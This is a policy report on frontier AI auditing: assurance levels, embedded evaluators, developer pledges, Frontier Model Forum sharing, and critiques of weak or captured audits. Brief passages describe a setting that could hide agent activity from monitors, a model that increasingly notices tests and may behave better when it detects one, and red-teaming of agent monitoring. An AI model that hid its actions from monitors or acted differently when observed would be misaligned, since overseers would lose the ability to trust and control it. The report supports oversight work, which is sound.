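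AAL-3, or high assurance, covers the whole company. Auditors have "white-box" access, which includes the model's weights, and can examine any system or decision. They monitor the models automatically, review major decisions as the company makes them, and check records of computing power for undisclosed training. Someone other than the company has to pay them. They would probably discover if the company had skipped its biological tests for an internal model. But someone could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring tools or the hardware, so a very suspicious outsider would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were extremely high.

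At AAL-4, or very high assurance, auditors assume that the company may be cheating and has plenty of money to do it. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, check the chips for tampering (which destroys some samples), and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues describe this as "treaty-grade" verification and think it might one day support a safety agreement between the United States and China. Some doubt would remain even then, because a cheat might invent a new method or find an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

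The table gives January 2026 estimates from Brundage and colleagues, who describe the costs as very uncertain. Their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume significant early investment.

| Level | Length of audit | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
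| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The second group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best. Money is probably not the main obstacle for these companies, since even several million dollars a year is small compared with what Anthropic expects to invest in its partnership with Accenture. Finding qualified auditors and protecting the company's secrets while they work may be harder.

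### How embedded assessments would work

One way to protect those secrets is embedded assessment, which brings the evaluators to the data. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published a design for it in September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that evaluators can get deeper access with less risk of leaks, because they can use company laptops and secure rooms and the developer doesn't have to expose sensitive systems over the internet.

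Evaluators inside the company can also examine things that outsiders would struggle to reproduce. The rules for monitoring AI agents, for instance, depend on the company's own software and change often. In a pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing one software setting could hide an agent's activity from the monitors, a flaw it described as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know the company's infrastructure.

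Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI missed the intrusion because its monitors of the models' written reasoning did not cover the cybersecurity tests involved. An embedded evaluator could have asked which activities the monitors skipped, though we can't know whether one would have asked in time. Apollo Research has a stake in the argument, since it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

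Training can change how a model responds to tests. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may behave better when it detects a test. Worrying behaviour can also appear during training and then disappear from view, so evaluators would learn more by testing several saved versions of the model than by testing only the last one.

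Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. They focus on developers' internal use of AI, partly because the early pilots covered it and outsiders can see little of it.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; restrictions on those agents; model alignment (whether models pursue the intended aims) | All three, as a minimum |
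| How should they gather information? | Testing systems, talking to staff, reading documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long should the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously |
| When should it take place? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
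| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand, and give evaluators editorial control |
| What should evaluators publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who should hear about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee first, then the board or another oversight body |

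The argument for continuous audits is that developers change their systems so often. A fixed visit is easier to plan, but the evaluators may run out of time just as they find something interesting, and the company can prepare for it in advance. Other industries already have permanent inspectors. In the United States, at least two work at each nuclear power plant, and a slaughterhouse can't operate without a federal inspector present. The main danger is that evaluators grow too close to the people they work beside. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company should regularly review the findings.

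Charnock and colleagues would let a developer correct factual errors and remove sensitive information from the published report, but not delete a finding just because it is embarrassing. The evaluators would tell readers whether any removal affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others. Some developers might prefer a clause that lets them block a report altogether. Such a clause could persuade more companies to take part, but it would also let them hide the reports the public most needs to see.

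Serious problems may need to go to the board because a safety manager may lack the power to force an expensive change, or may have reasons to play down the problem. Charnock and colleagues would eventually like evaluators to be able to alert a government body if the board also fails to act. They accept that this will be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

### The costs that supporters concede

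The most obvious drawback is the risk to trade secrets. Evaluators may overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to their work, and could later take that knowledge to a competitor. Developers can reduce the risk by restricting what evaluators take off site and requiring them to wait before joining a rival. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator under strict rules might be less of a risk than an employee who is free to move straight to another company.

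Legal trouble is harder to avoid. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court might do the same with an AI evaluator's findings. A company that volunteers for scrutiny could therefore be worse off than one that refuses it. Charnock and colleagues say developers will mostly have to accept this, because an assessment that could never uncover wrongdoing would provide little assurance.

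The assessments also take up scarce staff. Developers must provide engineers, lawyers and security teams, and tests on live systems can set off false alarms. The burden may be greater for evaluators, because few organisations have the necessary skills. If evaluators move people into developers' offices, they may have to cut back on research and pre-release testing, which could offset some of the gain in safety.

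Charnock and colleagues still think the benefits substantially outweigh the drawbacks. This is plausible, but they were judging from two short pilots, and a permanent team at a large developer might encounter problems that did not arise in the pilots.

### The chief executives' pledges

Embedded assessment became an active policy on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that efforts to prevent harm needed time to catch up (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei was worried that models were increasingly able to build their successors, and that the industry, including Anthropic, had suffered a string of safety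 incidents. Earlier that week, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards that limited the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, starting with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

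Embedded evaluators could support the later steps as well as the first. A company is more likely to slow down if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same, and the evaluators could check whether each company was keeping to an agreed limit on training or computing power. An agreement between rival governments would need much stronger verification, perhaps close to AAL-4.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei promised that evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. Anthropic could still remove information that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party. Those exceptions are wide enough to matter, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed.

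OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for embedded assessments but did not commit to hosting them. Critics such as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Evaluators were more welcoming, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the pledges might "not amount to much" if companies provided too little access or ignored the findings.

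Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to act on the pledges. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of partners but, like the researchers who spoke to NPR, thought the programme fell short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a separate agreement with the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge.

No law required either chief executive to make these promises, and a company can interpret a voluntary promise narrowly or drop it. In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for AI legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily to follow them.

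## The case for cooperation between AI developers

Common safety standards, the second step in Amodei's plan, would require competing companies to show restraint together. Supporters of cooperation think this is possible, and that developers reduce risk most when they share what they know. If one company has found and fixed a flaw, its rivals should be able to learn about it before an attacker exploits it. But a company also needs a reason to spend time on safety while its rivals rush ahead.

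### Why rivals may all test too little

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that customers, lawsuits and regulators push companies in most industries to make their products safe. These pressures are weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

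Competition can weaken the incentive further. If the largest reward goes to the first company to build a system, a company that tests carefully can lose its lead. One company cuts its testing to move ahead, and the others cut theirs to catch up. They end up in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. This is a collective action problem because everyone would be better off if they all cooperated, but each company expects to do better by not cooperating.

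The table illustrates the problem for two companies, A and B, using made-up payoffs. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B tests carefully | B cuts testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tests carefully | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts testing | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B tests carefully, developer A gets 4 by cutting its testing and 3 by testing carefully. If B cuts its testing, A gets 1 by cutting too and 0 by testing carefully. A therefore cuts its testing regardless of what B does, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 1, although both would have got 3 if they had both tested carefully.

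Askell and colleagues express A's choice as a formula. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will be careful. A should be careful if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *a* is A's payoff when both are careful, *b* when only A is careful, *c* when only A cuts its testing, and *d* when both do. With the numbers in the table, the condition becomes 3*p* > 3*p* + 1, which is never true, so A would cut its testing even if it trusted B completely.

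Now suppose that customers punish a company that cuts its testing alone, so that its payoff falls from 4 to 2. The condition becomes 3*p* > *p* + 1, so A should be careful if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful too. A's trust in B now affects its choice, because cheating no longer has such a high payoff.

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

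- **High trust:** each company expects the others to cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** companies gain a lot if they are all careful.
- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it is careful and its rivals are not.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by cutting corners while its rivals are careful.
- **Shared downside:** companies do badly if they all cut corners, for example because an accident would damage the whole industry.

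Pooled knowledge could reduce exposure by making careful work take fewer resources. If it raised the payoff for being careful alone from 0 to 0.5 in the modified example, A would need only a one-in-three chance that B would be careful too.

Companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it, but it benefits customers, so competition law tries to stop companies from cooperating to end it. A race to cut testing is also a collective action problem, but it hurts both the companies and the public.

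Askell and colleagues' analysis is deliberately pessimistic. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, although companies that enter a market later often do better. Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward cooperation and retaliate against cheating. But companies can't respond to cheating they can't detect, and most safety testing happens in private. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers open up gradually, each revealing a little more as the others do. They also recommend joint work on safety research, datasets and benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since gone further by testing each other's models.

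### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The main channel for private cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what it covers:

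- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data
- threats, such as the methods of a group that is trying to break into a developer's systems
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

A company that receives this information may use it only for safety and security, for instance to improve its filters or design a better test. Without this restriction, few developers would explain how their model acquired a dangerous skill, because a rival could use the explanation to build a better product.

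Members also worry about the law. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols under their information-sharing agreement. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It says the sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no figures for how many flaws they fixed or how quickly. The agreement is not public, as a 2025 forum comment, *The Frontier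 Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, noted, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

Sharing has not brought all members up to the same standard. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Gemini 3.1 was already a leading model at the start of the year, so its age may explain part of the difference. Even so, a company can know about a rival's jailbreaks without building equally good defences.

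The Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies the government after a serious event. It thinks voluntary channels are better for near misses, and warns that companies will share less if joining one creates a legal duty to report. This is probably true, but the argument also serves companies that want fewer legal duties.

### When members bring in outsiders

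Members can also learn from one another's use of outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes three reasons for using them.

Outside evaluators can check a developer's own assessment of its model. Suppose a developer reports that its model falls just short of its threshold for dangerous autonomous research. Evaluators could rerun the tests, which sometimes reveals coding errors or shows that a small change in the prompt alters the result. They could also examine whether the tests measure the right thing. A hacking exercise, for example, may measure skill at puzzles better than the ability to attack a real network. Or they could review how the developer used the results to justify releasing the model.

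Developers also use outside evaluators to make the evidence more robust. These evaluators choose their own methods or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. If they reach the same conclusion as the developer using different methods, that conclusion is more credible. Finally, developers use outsiders for the "supplementation" mentioned earlier, in which specialists such as biologists help them design their tests.

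The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while models closer to one might also benefit from independent methods. This is a sensible way to use scarce evaluators. But developers usually use their own tests to judge how close a model is to a threshold, so a company that underestimates its model may also order too little outside checking.

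The Forum's members think outside assessments should complement internal work and not replace it, because employees know their own systems best. The Forum would give evaluators the minimum information they need, which is much less than the employee-like access that Charnock and colleagues recommend. It also describes members' current practices without requiring any of them. Members differ in how they use third parties, and the results are difficult to compare without technical standards.

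### From discovering a flaw to notifying every developer

The Forum's agreement covers information that its members choose to share, but outside researchers also discover flaws. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Their reporting tool, FLARE-AI, does not rely on developers to share these reports with each other.

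Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes three companies' chatbots explain how to break into a computer network. The process would be as follows:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intentions use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? In this case the answers are no, yes and no. If the last answer were yes, the form would direct the researcher to the appropriate authorities, because it can be illegal even to possess or submit the evidence.
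2. The form selects the remaining questions. This flaw could help an attacker, so the form asks about malicious use. Only six fields are compulsory, but a researcher with more to say can fill in up to 30.
3. The researcher identifies the affected products. Developers want to know the exact version and whether the researcher reached it through a website, a direct software connection or another company's product. Most existing forms ask for little more than the model's name.
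4. FLARE-AI produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. It then suggests recipients, which might include the three developers, a security coordination centre and a public incident database.
5. The researcher chooses among them, and FLARE-AI sends the report to each. A researcher who prefers to handle this personally can download the report instead.

Each developer now has notice of the flaw, and its own staff must decide how urgent it is and whether to fix it.

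FLARE-AI requires less trust between rivals than the Forum's agreement does, because no company has to volunteer information to another. It also lets researchers remain anonymous, which only three of the 12 existing systems allowed. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including several major developers, and had security researchers try early versions with real flaws they had found. Some recipients have committed to connecting their systems to it.

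This is good evidence that people can use the form, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports by default, though each additional recipient increases the chance of a leak.

### Common technical standards

Two companies can receive the same jailbreak report and disagree about how serious it is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common scale for jailbreaks that could assist cyberattacks. The scale combines scores for how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A prompt that anyone can paste into a chatbot to get working attack code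 should therefore rank above one that takes an expert days and produces textbook material.

Anthropic published an early draft of its own jailbreak severity scale in July 2026. The Forum's version is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum still has to test whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly. If they don't, companies will share a vocabulary but may still fix the wrong flaws first.

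The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from red-teaming to the security of AI agents. The documents give new safety teams a useful starting point, but companies can ignore them. Askell and colleagues note that self-regulation has worked better in the US nuclear industry than in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator could impose penalties on nuclear operators.

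Three of the Forum's members are planning a body with a larger role. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are basing it on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

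*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies hope to launch the body, whose name is provisional, by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled inside the Trump administration. They have not said what the body could do to a company that broke its rules.

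Common rules would make it easier to see which companies were cutting corners, but the companies that write them may also favour themselves. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that Meta and many developers of open models are unlikely to be included in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry fear that these developers will have little say in standards that may later apply to them. Their absence would also be a problem for the founding companies, which would still have to compete with companies outside the agreement.

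### Why evaluators should publish evidence as well as verdicts

Nobody can write a good standard without knowing which safety methods work. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that current plans for audits and verification neglect this problem. Her main concern is loss of control, in which AI systems escape human oversight. She argues that researchers have no settled way to measure this risk and that developers' claims about it are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute.

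Cotra wants developers and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. If an evaluator describes what a company's monitoring of its AI agents checked, which incidents it missed and what the engineers changed, a rival can try the same changes on its own systems. The rival learns almost nothing it can use from a report that says only that the monitoring is adequate.

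Cotra says that AI developers mainly learn about each other's work from public documents, because legal and social obstacles make detailed private sharing so hard. She often talks to researchers who read other companies' papers and risk reports for practical ideas about training and monitoring, but these documents rarely contain enough detail. A private programme for sharing evidence between laboratories could help in theory, but she says people have tried this and found it "very difficult in practice".

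This and the Forum's account of successful sharing may both be right, although they seem to conflict. A jailbreak is small and self-contained, so a company can share it without revealing much about how it builds its models. Cotra wants companies to understand one another's safety methods well enough to reproduce them, which could expose far more of their private technology. Private channels are also still better for information that would help attackers. The 2025 forum comment suggested that companies might let rivals see some sensitive safety research that they would not publish, partly because this would carry less risk of bad publicity.

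Cotra sees two further benefits in publication. It lets scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, help set standards. It also lets readers judge the evaluators. A company could hire a friendly evaluator and receive a favourable verdict, but weak evidence would be harder to hide if the evaluator had to publish it.

Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. She thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could. Anthropic's redactions made METR's later assessment of the company less open. Developers may be least willing to publish evidence about how AI speeds up their research, since details that would help a rival supervise its AI researchers might also help the rival build better ones.

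## The case that audits and benchmarks give false assurance

Many critics reject the idea that a weak check is better than none, which supporters of audits and supporters of cooperation tend to assume. A company with a favourable report may release a model it would otherwise have held back, and the public may stop asking for anything stricter. The critics have little else in common. Some want much tougher oversight, some doubt that anyone knows how to audit an AI system, and others distrust the evaluators.

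### How a weak check can increase risk

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says outside assessments can "build confidence in safety claims". But if people become more confident than the evidence justifies, they may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

Suppose 20 of every 100 new models have a dangerous flaw. Each flawed model does 10 units of harm if anyone can use it, and 2 units if the company limits it to vetted customers. Without an audit, a cautious company limits all its models, and the expected harm is 40 units (20 × 2). The company then hires an auditor who finds half the flaws and never raises a false alarm. It fixes the 10 models the auditor catches and opens all 100 to the public. The 10 flawed models the auditor missed now do 100 units of harm (10 × 10), two and a half times as much as before.

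Let *d* be the share of flaws that the auditor catches, *H* the harm from a flawed model in open release, and *h* the harm in limited release. For this cautious company, the audit reduces harm only if

(1 − *d*) × *H* < *h*

With the numbers above, the auditor would have to catch more than 80% of the flaws.

But if the company would have opened all its models to the public anyway, the harm without an audit would be 200 units, and the same mediocre auditor would halve it. When nobody knows what the company would have done, the audit still reduces expected harm if the chance of an open release was above 37.5%. Disagreements about weak audits may therefore come from different assumptions about how cautious companies would be without them. Competition pushes developers to release quickly, so a weak audit probably helps with ordinary launches, but it is more dangerous when a company is nervous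 about a model and wants a reason to release it.

The auditor's report has some value in this example. Ninety models pass and ten of them are flawed, so a clean report reduces the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 11%. The extra harm comes from treating 11% as close to zero.

People have also overestimated checks that did take place. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR responded to confusion about whether it was an auditor by denying that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. METR described its early work on those models as "informal pilots" and said it had not meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight.

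### Evaluators who grow close to the company

Krywko spoke to two critics of Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo is a mathematician at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and, by his own account, has carried out audits at about 30 AI companies. He expects embedded auditors to enjoy Friday drinks with staff until "the staffers become almost your friends" and are hard to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

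Cultural capture happens when overseers come to share the outlook of the people they oversee, even without a bribe. An engineer might explain to an evaluator why a gap in the company's monitoring is harmless. The evaluator likes the engineer, who has usually been right before, and leaves the gap out of the report.

Contact with the staff can make an assessment less impartial, but keeping evaluators away from them would make it less informative. Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because giving them a million documents is no more useful than giving them nothing.

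*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR was too close to the industry even before it moved in. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

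Gyges also considers METR far too small for the job. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees had access to Anthropic's offices and internal tools in October. Six people could not meet the standard set by Chiodo, who says an audit team should match the development team role for role because a role with no counterpart "can't be audited".

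Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges' remaining objection is that the evaluators lack those supervisors' authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and METR's staff know it. Gyges ranks this as the least important objection, but it may matter most for false assurance, because the public could easily mistake METR for a regulator, and legislators might then see less need for a real one.

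Anthropic and the evaluators have partly answered these criticisms. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from 12 research organisations, would also rule out payments that depend on the findings. It asks companies to embed several organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ, which should offer some protection if one team forms friendships with company staff.

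The Forum also has a detailed independence standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard pays too little attention to friends, family and pending job offers. AEF-1 also can't remove an evaluator's fear that a harsh report will mean no invitation next time.

The evaluators' record is a better defence than their rules. In October an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR then announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities. In the same month it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Two people can evidently find serious problems, and evaluators do publish unwelcome conclusions. This is good evidence against complete capture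 but not against a milder kind, because readers can't tell which criticisms the evaluators softened or dropped.

### Assessments that protect the company

An assessment can also be done honestly and still do little for the people at risk. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system might "do more to protect AI companies than people". Such a system might overlook the main ways AI causes harm, or neglect the harms that affect people most.

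CDT gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An employer can say that its software passed an audit, while job applicants gain very little. A developer might similarly use a clean audit report in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. That would reduce its expected legal costs even if the model was as dangerous as before.

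CDT thinks third-party assessments could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that a developer lacks, and it has set out eight factors they need to be effective. It objects to poor design, which legislators can correct. For instance, they could widen the scope of a narrow law, but only if somebody checks whether the first version changed anything.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticized the White House's voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models because the public did not know who the evaluators were and would not see the reasoning behind their conclusions. It argued that the process therefore gives people who worry about AI safety "no real assurance." The government has good reasons to hide details that could help someone build a weapon, but those reasons don't obviously extend to the evaluators' names or general methods.

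### No agreed method to apply

Even a completely independent auditor needs a standard to audit against. Financial auditors apply accounting rules, so two competent auditors examining the same books should reach similar conclusions. AI auditors have no equivalent rules. CDT finds "little agreement around key risks and how they might arise", and notes that it is hard to predict how people will use an AI system.

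Existing tests also leave out important model behaviors. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, says many evaluations don't measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its responses to prompts vary. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps in others' tests.

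Experts disagree about basic technique. Chiodo wants auditors to sample how models behave when they can't detect that they're being observed, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce objects that random samples of a model's interactions don't help evaluators anticipate new problems. A good audit would probably combine samples of ordinary use with tests designed to provoke rare failures, but nobody has established how much of each would justify a clean report.

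Without an agreed method, a company can also look for a lenient evaluator. Suppose three evaluators each have an independent 50% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the company hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report, a flawed model will get a clean report 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). If the company has to publish all three, they will all miss the flaw only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Real evaluators often share methods and training, so they would tend to miss the same flaws, and using three would help less.

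The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit evaluators and fund them independently. It argues that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, since FAR.AI and Gray Swan publish their own tests of released models. But nobody outside a company can test its unreleased models without the company's permission.

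Defenders of current assessments reply that methods improve with use. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype process that assessors can already try. It includes a chart of responsibilities at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for the people responsible, a rubric for grading both the process and its results, and a template for the final report. Assessors who used it could at least compare their judgements, though a company with excellent documentation might still build a dangerous system.

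The lack of standards undermines bad results less than good ones. As with MLCommons' tests, a failure reveals a real weakness, even though a pass does not rule one out. Evaluators could therefore publish the faults they find and list what they did not test, without declaring any model safe.

California began setting rules for AI evaluators before it had defined an adequate audit. In September, its governor signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ AI evaluators, and another creating a registry of evaluators. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the governor also asked experts whether the state should define an adequate AI audit.

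### Objections to the evaluators' politics and funding

Other critics object to effective altruism, the movement that many evaluators come from. It encourages people to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. Curi reported in September that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too closely tied to the top AI companies. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, and it has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers.

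Bass (2026), a critic who posts on X, claimed that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds Anthropic stock whose value rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. In Bass's view, METR depends on this fortune through its funders and so belongs to a "regulatory capture machine". Gyges makes the narrower claim that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a RAND Corporation programme. Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. METR also accepts free use of AI companies' models for its research.

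These links are worth disclosing, but they are much weaker than a salary from Anthropic. METR would gain from a higher share price only if its funders became richer, gave more money away, and directed some of it to METR. Bass also accuses people in this network of exaggerating the dangers of AI. An evaluator who did that would cause false alarms rather than false assurance.

Bass argues that general fear of AI makes Anthropic's models seem more impressive and encourages regulation that suits the company. If this is right, METR's reviews should be gentler on Anthropic than on its rivals. METR has published criticism of both Anthropic and OpenAI, but there are too few comparable reviews to rule out a difference in treatment.

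A more careful version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a structure in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust a similar arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. Under METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about every conflict would trust the assessment materially less. Many outsiders probably would trust it less, even if every evaluator was honest.

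AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well qualified to evaluate their models. Some evaluators also depend less on developers' goodwill than others. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research says losing the organization's official relationships with AI developers would be unfortunate but would not threaten its existence.

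The alternatives to philanthropic money have problems too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they examine. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although the company has said pooled or government funding would be better. A critic who rejects both philanthropists and AI companies as funders is left mostly with governments, but the White House prefers to let the industry police itself.

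### Whether scrutiny favours large companies

Audits could also protect the biggest developers from competition, because much of the cost is the same for a company of any size. A basic audit at $500,000 would take 5% of the budget of a company that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.005% of the budget of one that spends $10 billion. If customers or governments insisted on audits, some small companies might leave the market. Aidan Gomez raised a similar concern about who sets the rules when he complained about a "cartel" of American developers.

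The flyingpenguin security blog post *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* extends this suspicion to the evaluators. It criticises METR for concluding, in a brief on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that real validation requires deep access to a company's internal systems. The blogger argues that METR presented a decades-old problem as new, and that this helps justify a permanent role for evaluators and suits large vendors that control access to their models.

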